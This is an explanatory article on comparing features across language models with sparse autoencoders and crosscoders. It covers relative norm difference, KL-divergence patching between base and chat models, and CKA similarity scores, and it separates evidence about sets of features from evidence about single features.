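# Which Features Do Two Models Share? Evidence About Sets of Features and Evidence About Single Features

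## Features, shared dictionaries and two kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by breaking its internal activity into pieces that people can understand. Researchers also compare networks by asking which of these pieces they share. The networks might be a language model before and after further training, or two models of different design that learned from the same text. A claim about thousands of pieces at once needs different evidence from a claim about a single piece.

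### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model processes the text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Pythia-160M, a small open model that Wang, Ge and colleagues studied in *Towards Universality* (2025), has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation.

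A vector of 768 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a representation linear in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In an invented example with only two dimensions, "French text" has the direction (1, 0) and "legal language" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A French contract that is French to degree 2 and legal to degree 1 then gives the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

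In the invented case, the activation measured along the French direction is 2.6 instead of 2, because the legal direction points partly the same way as the French one. Directions at right angles to each other would not interfere, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 of them. It has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which causes some interference.

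Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks trained on synthetic data. One of these networks had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored additional ones at closer angles, since features that seldom occur together rarely interfere with each other. They wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to full-sized models.

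Superposition would explain why single neurons make poor units of analysis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. If the meaningful units are directions across many neurons, researchers need a way to find them.

### Sparse autoencoders, latents and features

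The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation and computes a firing value for each entry in a large dictionary, with negative values set to zero. The decoder multiplies each firing value by a direction that belongs to that entry and adds up the results:

activation ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_m(x)·d_m + b

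Here x is the input, f_j(x) is the firing value of entry j, d_j is its decoder direction and b is a constant vector. Training rewards a close match to the original activation and a small number of non-zero firing values. The dictionary has many entries, but only a few have non-zero firing values for any one token. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 entries for Pythia's 768-number activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a single-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and influential use of it. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

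That summary calls the dictionary entries "features", as many papers do, but the distinction between entries and features matters when comparing models. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reserve the word "latent" for the learned entry, which consists of a firing rule f_j and a direction d_j. A feature is a property of the model's own representations or behaviour, not of the dictionary, and a latent may or may not capture it. A single feature can be spread over several latents, and a more specific latent can absorb part of a general one. "Feature" is harder to define, and Elhage and colleagues, who weighed three working definitions, warned against settling on one too early.

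### One dictionary for two models

If each of two models has its own dictionary, somebody has to match the entries afterwards. The crosscoder avoids that step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic as a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, or several models, at once. For two models the recipe is short. Run the same text through both, join the two activations end to end, and train one sparse autoencoder on the double-length vector. (The crosscoder's penalty on firing differs a little from the ordinary one.) Each latent then has one firing value, which the encoder computes from both activations together, and two decoder directions, one per model. In the notation of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, who compared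 a base model with the chat model made from it, the two reconstructions are:

base activation ≈ Σ_j f_j(x)·d_j(base) + b(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ_j f_j(x)·d_j(chat) + b(chat)

f_j(x) has the same value in both lines, so inside a crosscoder, latent j fires on a given token for both models or for neither. The models can differ only in what the latent adds to each model's activation when it fires.

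Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for their *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Its dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which about 81 fire on an average input. Latent 15, for example, seems to fire at the end of acronyms in parentheses. In both models it makes a closing parenthesis more likely as the next token.

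How does anyone decide that a latent belongs to both models? The common method compares the lengths of its two decoder directions. If a latent contributes nothing to the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference, which Minder and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues, turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1:

Δ(j) = ½ × [1 + (‖d_j(chat)‖ − ‖d_j(base)‖) / max(‖d_j(chat)‖, ‖d_j(base)‖)]

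The double bars stand for length. Suppose a latent has decoder lengths 2.0 in the chat model and 1.8 in the base model. The difference is 0.2 and the larger length is 2.0, so Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55. If the lengths were swapped, Δ would be ½ × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ lies between 0 and 0.1, chat-only between 0.9 and 1, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6, so this latent is shared either way. These cut-offs mean that a latent is shared if its shorter direction is at least 80 per cent as long as its longer one, and belongs to one model if the shorter is at most 20 per cent as long.

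| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | shared |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.45 | shared |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.65 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.925 | chat-only |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | base-only |

The cut-offs are conventions. When Kissane and colleagues checked the directions of their shared latents, they counted every latent from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, a range that would include the third row of the table. The midpoint is not quite neutral, because Minder and colleagues found larger activations in their chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of Δ somewhat to the right.

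Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a dictionary of one million latents. The lengths fell into three clear clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, and nearly all the rest were shared. Kissane and colleagues found the same three clusters in Gemma, with about 60 base-only latents and about 225 chat-only ones.

Δ depends only on length, however, so two arrows of length 2.0 and 1.8 have the same Δ whether they point the same way, at right angles or in opposite directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the Claude comparison, almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the finetuned model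 was using an old concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate further. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. It reports that some latents with Δ between 0.3 and 0.7 had cosines close to −1.

So the label "shared" depends on two lengths. Training can distort those lengths because crosscoders have a built-in bias toward shared latents, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out. Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling as a separate check on latents that the lengths assign to only one model.

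### Comparing outputs and intervening

Each model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, whatever its internal features. The standard measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln[P(token)/Q(token)].

Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens. After "The cat sat on the", a chat model gives "mat" 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. Somebody alters the model's activations, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence of the altered distribution from the original is

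0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 ≈ 0.092.

If the alteration had left the probabilities unchanged, every logarithm would be zero and so would the total. If it had swapped the probabilities of "mat" and "roof", giving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 1.17. The order of the two distributions matters, so exchanging P and Q in the first calculation gives 0.085 instead of 0.092. Researchers average the divergence over many token positions, and a low average can hide a few positions where the outputs differ greatly.

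Ablation removes a latent's contribution, f_j(x)·d_j, from the activation and then runs the remaining layers, so any change in the output is an effect of the removal. Steering adds a direction to the activation, at a chosen strength, to push the model towards some behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off the activation, such as whether a user's message contains a false statement. It does not change the model. An edit, or feature surgery, deletes, weakens or replaces chosen features, either while the model runs or permanently.

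### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that different networks contain the same features is older than any of these dictionaries. Olah and colleagues gave the best-known statement of it in 2020, as the third of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.) They had found curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in four image models of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal.

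They also saw that correlated activity could mislead. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies are different features, but their activity would correlate strongly because they would respond to many of the same photographs. They wanted to characterise several features and then show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. Their glossary defines a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks". To be usable, that definition has to specify the models and the tests, so that a feature is universal for a stated group of models if it passes stated tests, as a single feature, in every one of them.

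A related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that models trained on similar data may arrive at related geometries. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note that researchers dispute how far this convergence goes, and they treat the hypothesis as background to their shared dictionary, not as a premise. That seems right, because two spaces can have a similar overall shape even if a given direction in one has no good counterpart in the other.

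### Set claims and member claims

Suppose, then, that a crosscoder for two models contains several thousand latents with the label "shared". Two quite different statements might follow.

The first is a set claim: the shared latents together account for much of the similarity between the two models' outputs. The evidence for it comes from measuring the whole set, for instance the change in KL divergence when researchers insert or remove all the shared latents at once.

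The second is a member claim, for example that latent 4,217 is the same feature in both models. The evidence has to be a score for that latent, with a control that shows what score an unrelated latent would get. The claim must also specify what "same" compares, such as decoder directions, firing patterns or effects on the output. The choice matters because decoder directions can agree while the encoders, which decide when a latent fires, do not, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found with dictionaries trained on models that differed in their random seed.

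A set claim can be true and useful even when particular member claims are false. Conversely, a latent that fires once in a million tokens may be exactly the same feature in both models but contribute almost nothing to the similarity of their outputs. Suvorikova and colleagues describe the limitation of set-level numbers: "An aggregate score alone does not locate disagreement."

An average is a set claim even when every latent was scored separately. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and for each Pythia latent they found the Mamba latent whose firing correlated with it best. These best correlations averaged 0.681. More than a quarter of the Pythia latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, so many others must have been well below the mean. To learn about latent 4,217, we would need its own correlation, and even that would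 be evidence only about firing.

People want member claims because they interpret dictionaries one latent at a time and hope to reuse that work. After training a dictionary for a new model, somebody, or more often another language model, must describe what each latent responds to. Ognev and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders whose dictionaries contain millions of latents that need automated descriptions. If a particular latent has a counterpart for the same feature in the next model, its description can be reused. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* optimistically describes porting an interpretation between models as "a single matrix multiplication". Wang and colleagues raise the longer-term question of whether what researchers learn about today's models will be of any use for later ones. At best, Olah and colleagues imagined, a "periodic table of visual features"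 would hold across models; at worst, the field could study only a handful of important models and hope they stopped changing.

Mistaking one feature for another matters more when the feature is used for a probe, a steering vector or an edit. A probe that detects false statements in one model may, in another, detect a direction that only correlates with them in the test data. A steering vector may change a different behaviour in the second model. An edit that deletes latent 4,217 because it carried something harmful in the first model could delete something harmless, or something needed, in the second, and leave the harmful feature in place. These operations act on particular features, so a good score for the whole shared set doesn't prevent someone from choosing the wrong one. For other purposes, such as estimating how much of a chat model's behaviour was already present in its base model,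 a claim about the whole set is enough.

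## KL bridging: what patching a set of features measures

One way to get evidence about a set of latents is to insert the whole set into a running model and measure how the output changes. Minder and colleagues did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to find which latents matter most for the difference in behaviour between the two models, and how much of that difference their crosscoders had captured. They had trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 fire on an average token. To keep that number low, the L1 crosscoder's training penalises every latent that fires, in proportion to its firing value and decoder lengths, while the BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text.

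### From the base activation to the chat output

At each position in a text, the procedure is:

1. Run both models on the text and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Compute the crosscoder's firing value f_j(x) for every latent.
3. Choose a set S of latents. Start from the base activation and, for each latent in S, take out what it adds to the base model and put in what it adds to the chat model.
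4. Substitute the result for the chat model's own activation at layer 13, and run the rest of the chat model. (Researchers call such a substitution patching.)
5. Compute the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and those of the untouched chat model.

In symbols, the patched activation is

h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ_{j in S} f_j(x)·[d_j(chat) − d_j(base)].

If S is empty, the chat model's later layers receive the plain base activation and the divergence should be at its largest. A set that matters brings it down, and the usual score is the fraction of the gap that disappears:

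share of gap closed = 1 − KL(with S patched) / KL(with nothing patched).

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio for a single model under two prompts. Copying the entire difference between the two activations at one late position closed 83 to 92 per cent of the gap, depending on the pair of prompts.

"KL bridging" is a descriptive name for the Gemma design, not an established term, although Minder and colleagues write of latents that "bridge the gap" between the models. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) credit the nearest published term, "bridging loss", to Gao and colleagues. This loss is the KL divergence that results when one model's activations run through the remaining layers of another. Hu and colleagues use it as a training signal, with whole activations instead of chosen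 sets of latents.

The experiment's design limits what it can measure in two ways. Every condition uses the chat model's upper layers, so the experiment covers only the differences that have built up by layer 13. The encoder also reads both models' activations, so the firing values carry information from the chat model into the patch. Minder and colleagues introduce the experiment by asking whether one could transform the base model into the chat model with little compute. The patch alone can't do that, because computing it requires running the chat model. Aleksandrov and colleagues faced the same limitation with their copied differences, and then trained a separate map that predicts the correction from the unadapted activation alone.

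### How much of the gap the latents close

Minder and colleagues tested on 512 chat interactions, taking the users' requests from an existing dataset and having the chat model write the responses. They averaged the divergence over whole responses and also over tokens 2 to 10, since the two models differ most at the start of an answer. The divergence between base and chat was 0.482 over whole responses and 1.69 over tokens 2 to 10. It is probably lower later in the response because both models are given the text so far, and after a few sentences of a chat-style answer even a base model can predict how it continues.

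The experiment has three baselines. "None" patches nothing, "Error" concerns what the dictionary misses, and "All" patches every latent in the dictionary. All closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over the nine early tokens. Minder and colleagues treat All as the lowest divergence the crosscoder can reach. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because some latents may push the output away from the chat model's, and leaving those out would lower the divergence further.

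For the main comparison, they took the 3,176 latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative norm difference, meaning those most specific to the chat model. The L1 crosscoder has the same number of chat-only latents. They split the 3,176 into halves by rank. Over the nine early tokens, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower half 6 per cent. The upper 1,588 latents, about 2 per cent of the dictionary, therefore closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary did. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm difference failed to identify the more important half, but ranking by latent scaling succeeded. The L1 results were similar on 700,000 tokens from another chat dataset, with responses written by a different model.

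That is good evidence that the upper half matters more, but weaker evidence that its directions are special. The two halves contain the same number of latents, but patching the upper half probably moves the activation further. A latent with almost no base direction contributes its full chat direction to the patch. If a latent's base direction points the same way as its chat direction and is half as long, the latent contributes only half as much per unit of firing. Ranking latents by norm difference therefore also roughly ranks them by how far each can move the activation.

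Minder and colleagues also tested a patch based on token position instead of latents. They inserted the true chat activation at template tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and left the base activation everywhere else. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. With this patch, the divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the nine early tokens. If the divergences started at 0.482 and 1.69 respectively, the patch closed about 50 and 70 per cent of the gap.

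The template patch comes close to All while changing only a handful of positions, which suggests that much of the chat behaviour passes through those positions. The two are not directly comparable, however, because the template patch inserts the complete chat activation, including whatever the dictionary failed to learn. The averages begin at token 2 for the same reason. The model predicts the first token of its response from a template token, where this patch has the true activation and would have an unfair advantage.

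### What the dictionary leaves out

Every activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and an error, the part that the reconstruction misses. Writing r for reconstruction and e for error, h_base = r_base + e_base and h_chat = r_chat + e_chat. The All patch exchanges the reconstructions and keeps the base model's error:

h_all = r_chat + e_base.

The Error baseline makes the opposite exchange:

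h_error = r_base + e_chat.

If the error were noise, h_error would do no better than the plain base activation. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that swapping the reconstructions recovered about 60 per cent of the KL gap, as did swapping the errors. The error, which is the part of the activation the crosscoder missed, was therefore about as useful as the reconstruction for imitating the chat model.

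The two percentages add up to 120, although the two exchanges together equal h_chat − h_base and would restore the chat activation exactly. The percentages need not add up to 100, because the later layers are nonlinear and KL divergence cannot be divided among parts. Either exchange alone may be enough to make the model give a chat-like answer, which leaves less for the other to add. So the 59 per cent for All does not mean that 41 per cent of the chat behaviour lies outside the dictionary.

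Hu and colleagues similarly found that the effect of a class of features depended on which other features were present. They added and removed classes of features that distinguish a reasoning model from its base. Adding the reasoning-related class to a baseline without it lengthened answers by 2,729 tokens on average, and removing the same class from the full set shortened them by 4,422.

The follow-up post also reports results for a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. Its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the gap, while its error recovered only 30 per cent. Even a small version with 2,304 latents recovered 82 per cent. A sparse dictionary can evidently learn much of what the crosscoder left in its error. But this autoencoder can't help identify shared features, because anything identical in the two models cancels before training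 starts. If both models have a feature that the crosscoder missed, it will be in the error for each model, so results about the shared latents cover only the shared features that the crosscoder learned.

### Why shared latents need the subtraction

The formula for h_S appears in two forms across versions of the paper by Minder and colleagues. One subtracts the base direction, as above, and the other only adds f_j(x)·d_j(chat). According to a footnote in the paper, the choice hardly matters for chat-only latents because their base directions have almost no length.

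Subtracting the base direction matters a lot for shared latents. In a made-up two-dimensional example, suppose the base activation is (3, 1) and a shared latent fires with value 2. Its base direction is (1, 0) and its chat direction is (1.1, 0). The base activation already contains 2 × (1, 0) from this latent. With the subtraction, the patch adds 2 × (0.1, 0) and gives (3.2, 1). Without it, the patch adds 2 × (1.1, 0) and gives (5.2, 1), which counts the same feature twice.

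The definition of All shows that the subtracted form is right for a set that includes shared latents. Summing this form over the whole dictionary replaces the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and leaves e_base in place, consistent with h_all = r_chat + e_base. (A small discrepancy remains because each reconstruction also includes a constant vector b, and the sum over latents does not swap these constants.) Summing the shorter form would add the chat reconstruction to the base one, making the result roughly twice as large as a normal activation.

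Once the subtraction is in place, a latent's effect on the patch depends on the gap between its two decoder directions. If both directions have length 2 and the latent fires with value 1, the cosine between them determines how far the patch moves the activation:

| Cosine between base and chat direction | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 2.83 |
| −1 | 4 |

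All five latents would have a relative norm difference of 0.5 and the label "shared". The first is the ideal shared latent, and patching it changes nothing. A set of such latents would close 0 per cent of the gap, however much it contributed to what the two models have in common. If patching the shared set did close a large part of the gap, its latents would have to differ between the models in ways that affect the output. Gap-closing is therefore the wrong test for shared latents, because perfectly shared latents and completely irrelevant ones get the same score.

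The directions need checking before anyone assumes the patch is small. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports many latents labeled "shared" whose two directions had a cosine near zero. Even when latents are well aligned, their small differences might add up, since dozens of latents fire on each token and the differences could point the same way. Minder and colleagues did not test the shared set by itself, and they list the shared latents among their limitations as "relatively unexplored".

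### Two designs that test a shared set

Finding out what shared latents contribute to similarity requires interfering with that similarity. Two designs that follow from the algebra would do this. Neither Minder and colleagues nor the other researchers cited here ran these experiments on the shared latents of two models.

**Remove the shared set from both models.** For each model m, subtract the shared latents' contribution from its own activation,

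h_m′ = h_m − Σ_{j in S} f_j(x)·d_j(m),

and run each model's own later layers. Then compare the KL divergence between the two models' outputs before and after the removal. If the shared set helps to make the outputs alike, they should move apart. Suppose the divergence is 0.5 before the removal and 2.0 after it, while removing comparable random sets raises it to 0.9. The shared set would then account for much more of the likeness than an arbitrary set of that size.

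This design can mislead if it damages the models. A language model that loses most of its usual activation may predict very common words regardless of the text. If both models did this, the divergence between them would fall even though the removed latents had been essential to both. Experimenters should therefore also report how far each model's output has moved from its intact output, and should start with subsets that leave both models working.

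**Keep only the shared set.** Replace each model's activation with the part that the shared latents supply,

h_m″ = b(m) + Σ_{j in S} f_j(x)·d_j(m),

and again run each model's own later layers. A low divergence between the outputs means that the shared latents are enough to keep the models alike. Here too the outputs could agree because both are bland, so each model's output must also stay reasonably close to what that model normally produces.

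With a crosscoder, the keep-only design gives both models the same firing values, so if a latent responds only to something in the chat model, the patch will switch it on in the base model too. Some of the agreement between the models' outputs therefore comes from the design, and more data won't remove it. It would be better to compute the firing values separately from each model's activation and then check whether the outputs still agree.

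*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this arrangement. Its dictionary computes the shared latents' firing values separately for each model, and one term of its training loss measures how well the shared latents alone reconstruct each model's activation. Another term pushes the firing values of different models towards agreement, so their agreement is partly a product of training. But the reconstruction term measures squared distance between activations rather than the effect on outputs, and a dictionary can do worse on the first while doing better on the second. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the dictionary of differences explained less of the variance in its training data than an autoencoder trained on chat activations did (82 per cent against 91), but it reproduced the chat model's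 behaviour better.

The experiment closest to a direct test compares languages within one model. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models each solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages. They took the dictionary features that fired on the same problem in two languages, and replaced the firing values in one language with those from the other. They kept the reconstruction error unchanged, so the patch altered only dictionary features. If the features are interchangeable, the next-token probabilities should barely change.

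Their two controls, random firing values and values from a different problem, are worth copying. Swapping in values from the same problem disturbed the output less than random values did in 93 per cent of comparisons, and less than values from a different problem did in 86 per cent. Their main score, "KL per shared feature", divides the disturbance from the whole swap by the number of features in it, so despite its name it measures the set, not single features. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't allow this swap between two models, because each latent has only one firing value for both models, which leaves nothing to exchange.

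### Vocabulary, direction and matched sets

Computing a KL divergence between two models' outputs requires the models to have the same vocabulary and split the text at the same places. The two versions of Gemma do both. Their activations also have the same number of dimensions, which bridging requires because it feeds one model's activation to the other's layers. The removal and keep-only designs don't require equal dimensions, since each model continues with its own layers, but they still compare outputs and so require the same vocabulary and splits. Ognev and colleagues had to align windows of text between their four models, which split text differently.

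The order of the two distributions changes the share of the gap closed as well as the divergence itself. Minder and colleagues put the patched distribution first, and Aleksandrov and colleagues put the target first. In an invented example with three tokens, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 with the base activation, and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 with the patch. When the patched distribution comes first, the divergence drops from 1.51 to 0.43, closing 71 per cent of the gap. When the chat distribution comes first, it drops from 0.84 to 0.19, closing 78 per cent. The first order more heavily penalises probability that the patched model gives to tokens the chat model nearly rules out, and the second penalises probability missing from tokens the chat model favours. The chat model is the natural target in a bridging experiment, but neither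 model is in the removal and keep-only designs, so it makes sense to report both orders for those.

The last requirement is a comparison set of latents, and matching the shared set in number isn't enough. When Hu and colleagues removed 16,200 reasoning-related features, the output moved by a KL divergence of 0.053. Removing 84,700 features for general language moved it by 0.054, and removing 64,500 for technical subjects moved it by only 0.025. The comparison set should also match the shared set in how often its latents fire and in the size of the vector they add to the activation when they fire. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) made a comparison of this kind for ablation in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, and found that the most active features changed the output more than other features with matched firing values. They also subtracted the divergence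 that comes from passing the activation through the dictionary at all, and the keep-only design needs the same correction.

The number of shared latents makes it hard to find a comparison set of equal size. In one count by Minder and colleagues, 62,373 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents had the label "shared", which leaves only 11,355 others. One could instead draw many smaller subsets of shared latents and match each with latents from the remainder. Or one could remove the whole shared set in one run and, in another, subtract from each activation a random vector of the same length as the shared set's contribution. Aleksandrov and colleagues used a random control of that kind when they added the average difference between two prompt conditions to a model's activations. The average difference did no better than a random direction of equal length, although it had looked like the obvious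 carrier of the new behaviour.

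## Similarity scores over whole representations

KL bridging compares the outputs of two models, so the models must share a vocabulary. A more common kind of set-level evidence is a single score for how similar the two models' activations are. The models can then differ in width, design and vocabulary, as long as both process the same inputs.

### Centred kernel alignment

Dimension 12 of one model's activation has no natural counterpart in another model, even if both have a dimension 12. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) avoids this problem by measuring how similar every two inputs are inside each model, then comparing the two tables of similarities. If both models place two recipes close together and a contract far from both, the tables agree, regardless of which dimensions each model uses.

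The score for this comparison is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input, one column per dimension, and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the result is the cosine between the two tables of similarities. It lies between 0 and 1.

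Suppose model A gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B rotates A's activations by 90 degrees and doubles their length. CKA between A and B is 1, because the score ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Model C triples the first coordinate of A's activations and leaves the second alone. CKA between A and C is 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) ≈ 0.78, so uneven stretching changes the score. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that looks for the best-correlated combinations of dimensions, ignores uneven stretching as well as rotation and uniform scaling. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds where several other scores failed.

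Two properties of the formula matter for shared features. The first is that strong features dominate the score. For example, two models might each have eleven uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 3 and ten with a standard deviation of 1. If the models share only the strong feature, CKA is 81/91, or 0.89.

Using a small number of inputs also inflates the score. Even for two sets of independent random noise, each with n inputs and p dimensions, CKA is roughly p/(p + n). With 200 inputs and 3,000 dimensions, that is 0.94. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which reduces the inflation by an amount that depends on the model.

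### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They ran 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 200 problems each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. The main group contained 14 of the models, which gave 91 pairs. The two largest models served as a check on scale.

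| What they compared | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision stage | 0.274 |
| Pairs of trained models | 0.612 |
| Pairs of randomly initialised models | 0.864 |

Different models' activations are more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, the reverse of what one would expect if models became alike by getting things right. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which would make activations less distinctive and so more alike across models. In six models, they found more diffuse attention on the problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation.

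Adding the two largest models hardly changed the result (0.901 against 0.839), but the result varied by subject. The order reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the gap was only 0.007 for everyday situations. The effect therefore comes from science and common misconceptions. Usama and Chang propose that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs its own test.

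The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224, while the models' activations have a few thousand dimensions, so noise alone can produce high similarity scores. As a second measure, the researchers found the five nearest other problems to each problem in each model and calculated the fraction that the two models shared. This was 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones, compared with less than 0.03 expected by chance. The models therefore probably do represent hard problems more similarly than easy ones, even if 0.897 is too high as an absolute figure.

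The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is much larger, and 89 of the 91 pairs show a drop of more than 0.40. The decision stage begins at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that interpretability findings about how models read their input should carry over to other models, but findings about late reasoning should not. But they also report a mean CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.274 figure is weak evidence for a boundary between findings that carry over and findings that don't.

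The most useful result is that pairs of models with random weights scored higher than trained pairs, on both CKA and the nearest-neighbour measure (0.592 against 0.435 on the latter). Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and training makes them less so. The CKA figures alone can't establish that, because with 800 inputs and 3,000 dimensions pure noise would score about 0.79, more than the trained pairs did. Still, a high score isn't evidence of learned features unless it exceeds the score of untrained networks on the same inputs.

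### A shared signal that the models barely use

The same study also tests something more specific than a whole space. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to predict whether a second model would. The models differ in width, and the published method does not specify how a probe fits activations of another size. The transferred probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent with shuffled labels and 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. They therefore beat the majority guess by only about three percentage points, although they did so in 78 of the 91 pairs.

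They then removed the part of the activation that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 per cent changed. There were only five such problems, so they repeated the test on problems that at least ten models had solved. Eight models each had 60 to 100 usable problems, and on average 5.5 per cent of answers changed, with a range of 3 to 7 per cent.

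Information about correctness was slightly readable across models, but removing it rarely changed their answers. This may be because a probe could predict success by detecting that a question is easy, and a model can lose that information without changing its answer. The 5.5 per cent rate also has no matched control, such as removing a random part of equal size, to show whether it is more than any small disturbance would cause. By comparison, switching off single attention heads, a much cruder intervention, changed up to 63 per cent of answers in one model.

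### Why similar function does not require similar representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that representation and function can separate completely, in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity. It multiplies the input x by the weights W₁ to get a hidden representation, and multiplies that by W₂ to get the output:

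output = W₂W₁x

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. In the earlier example, if model C's second layer divides the first coordinate by three, model C computes exactly what model A computes, yet the CKA between them is 0.78. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden representations, and a CKA of 1, can have different second layers and give different outputs.

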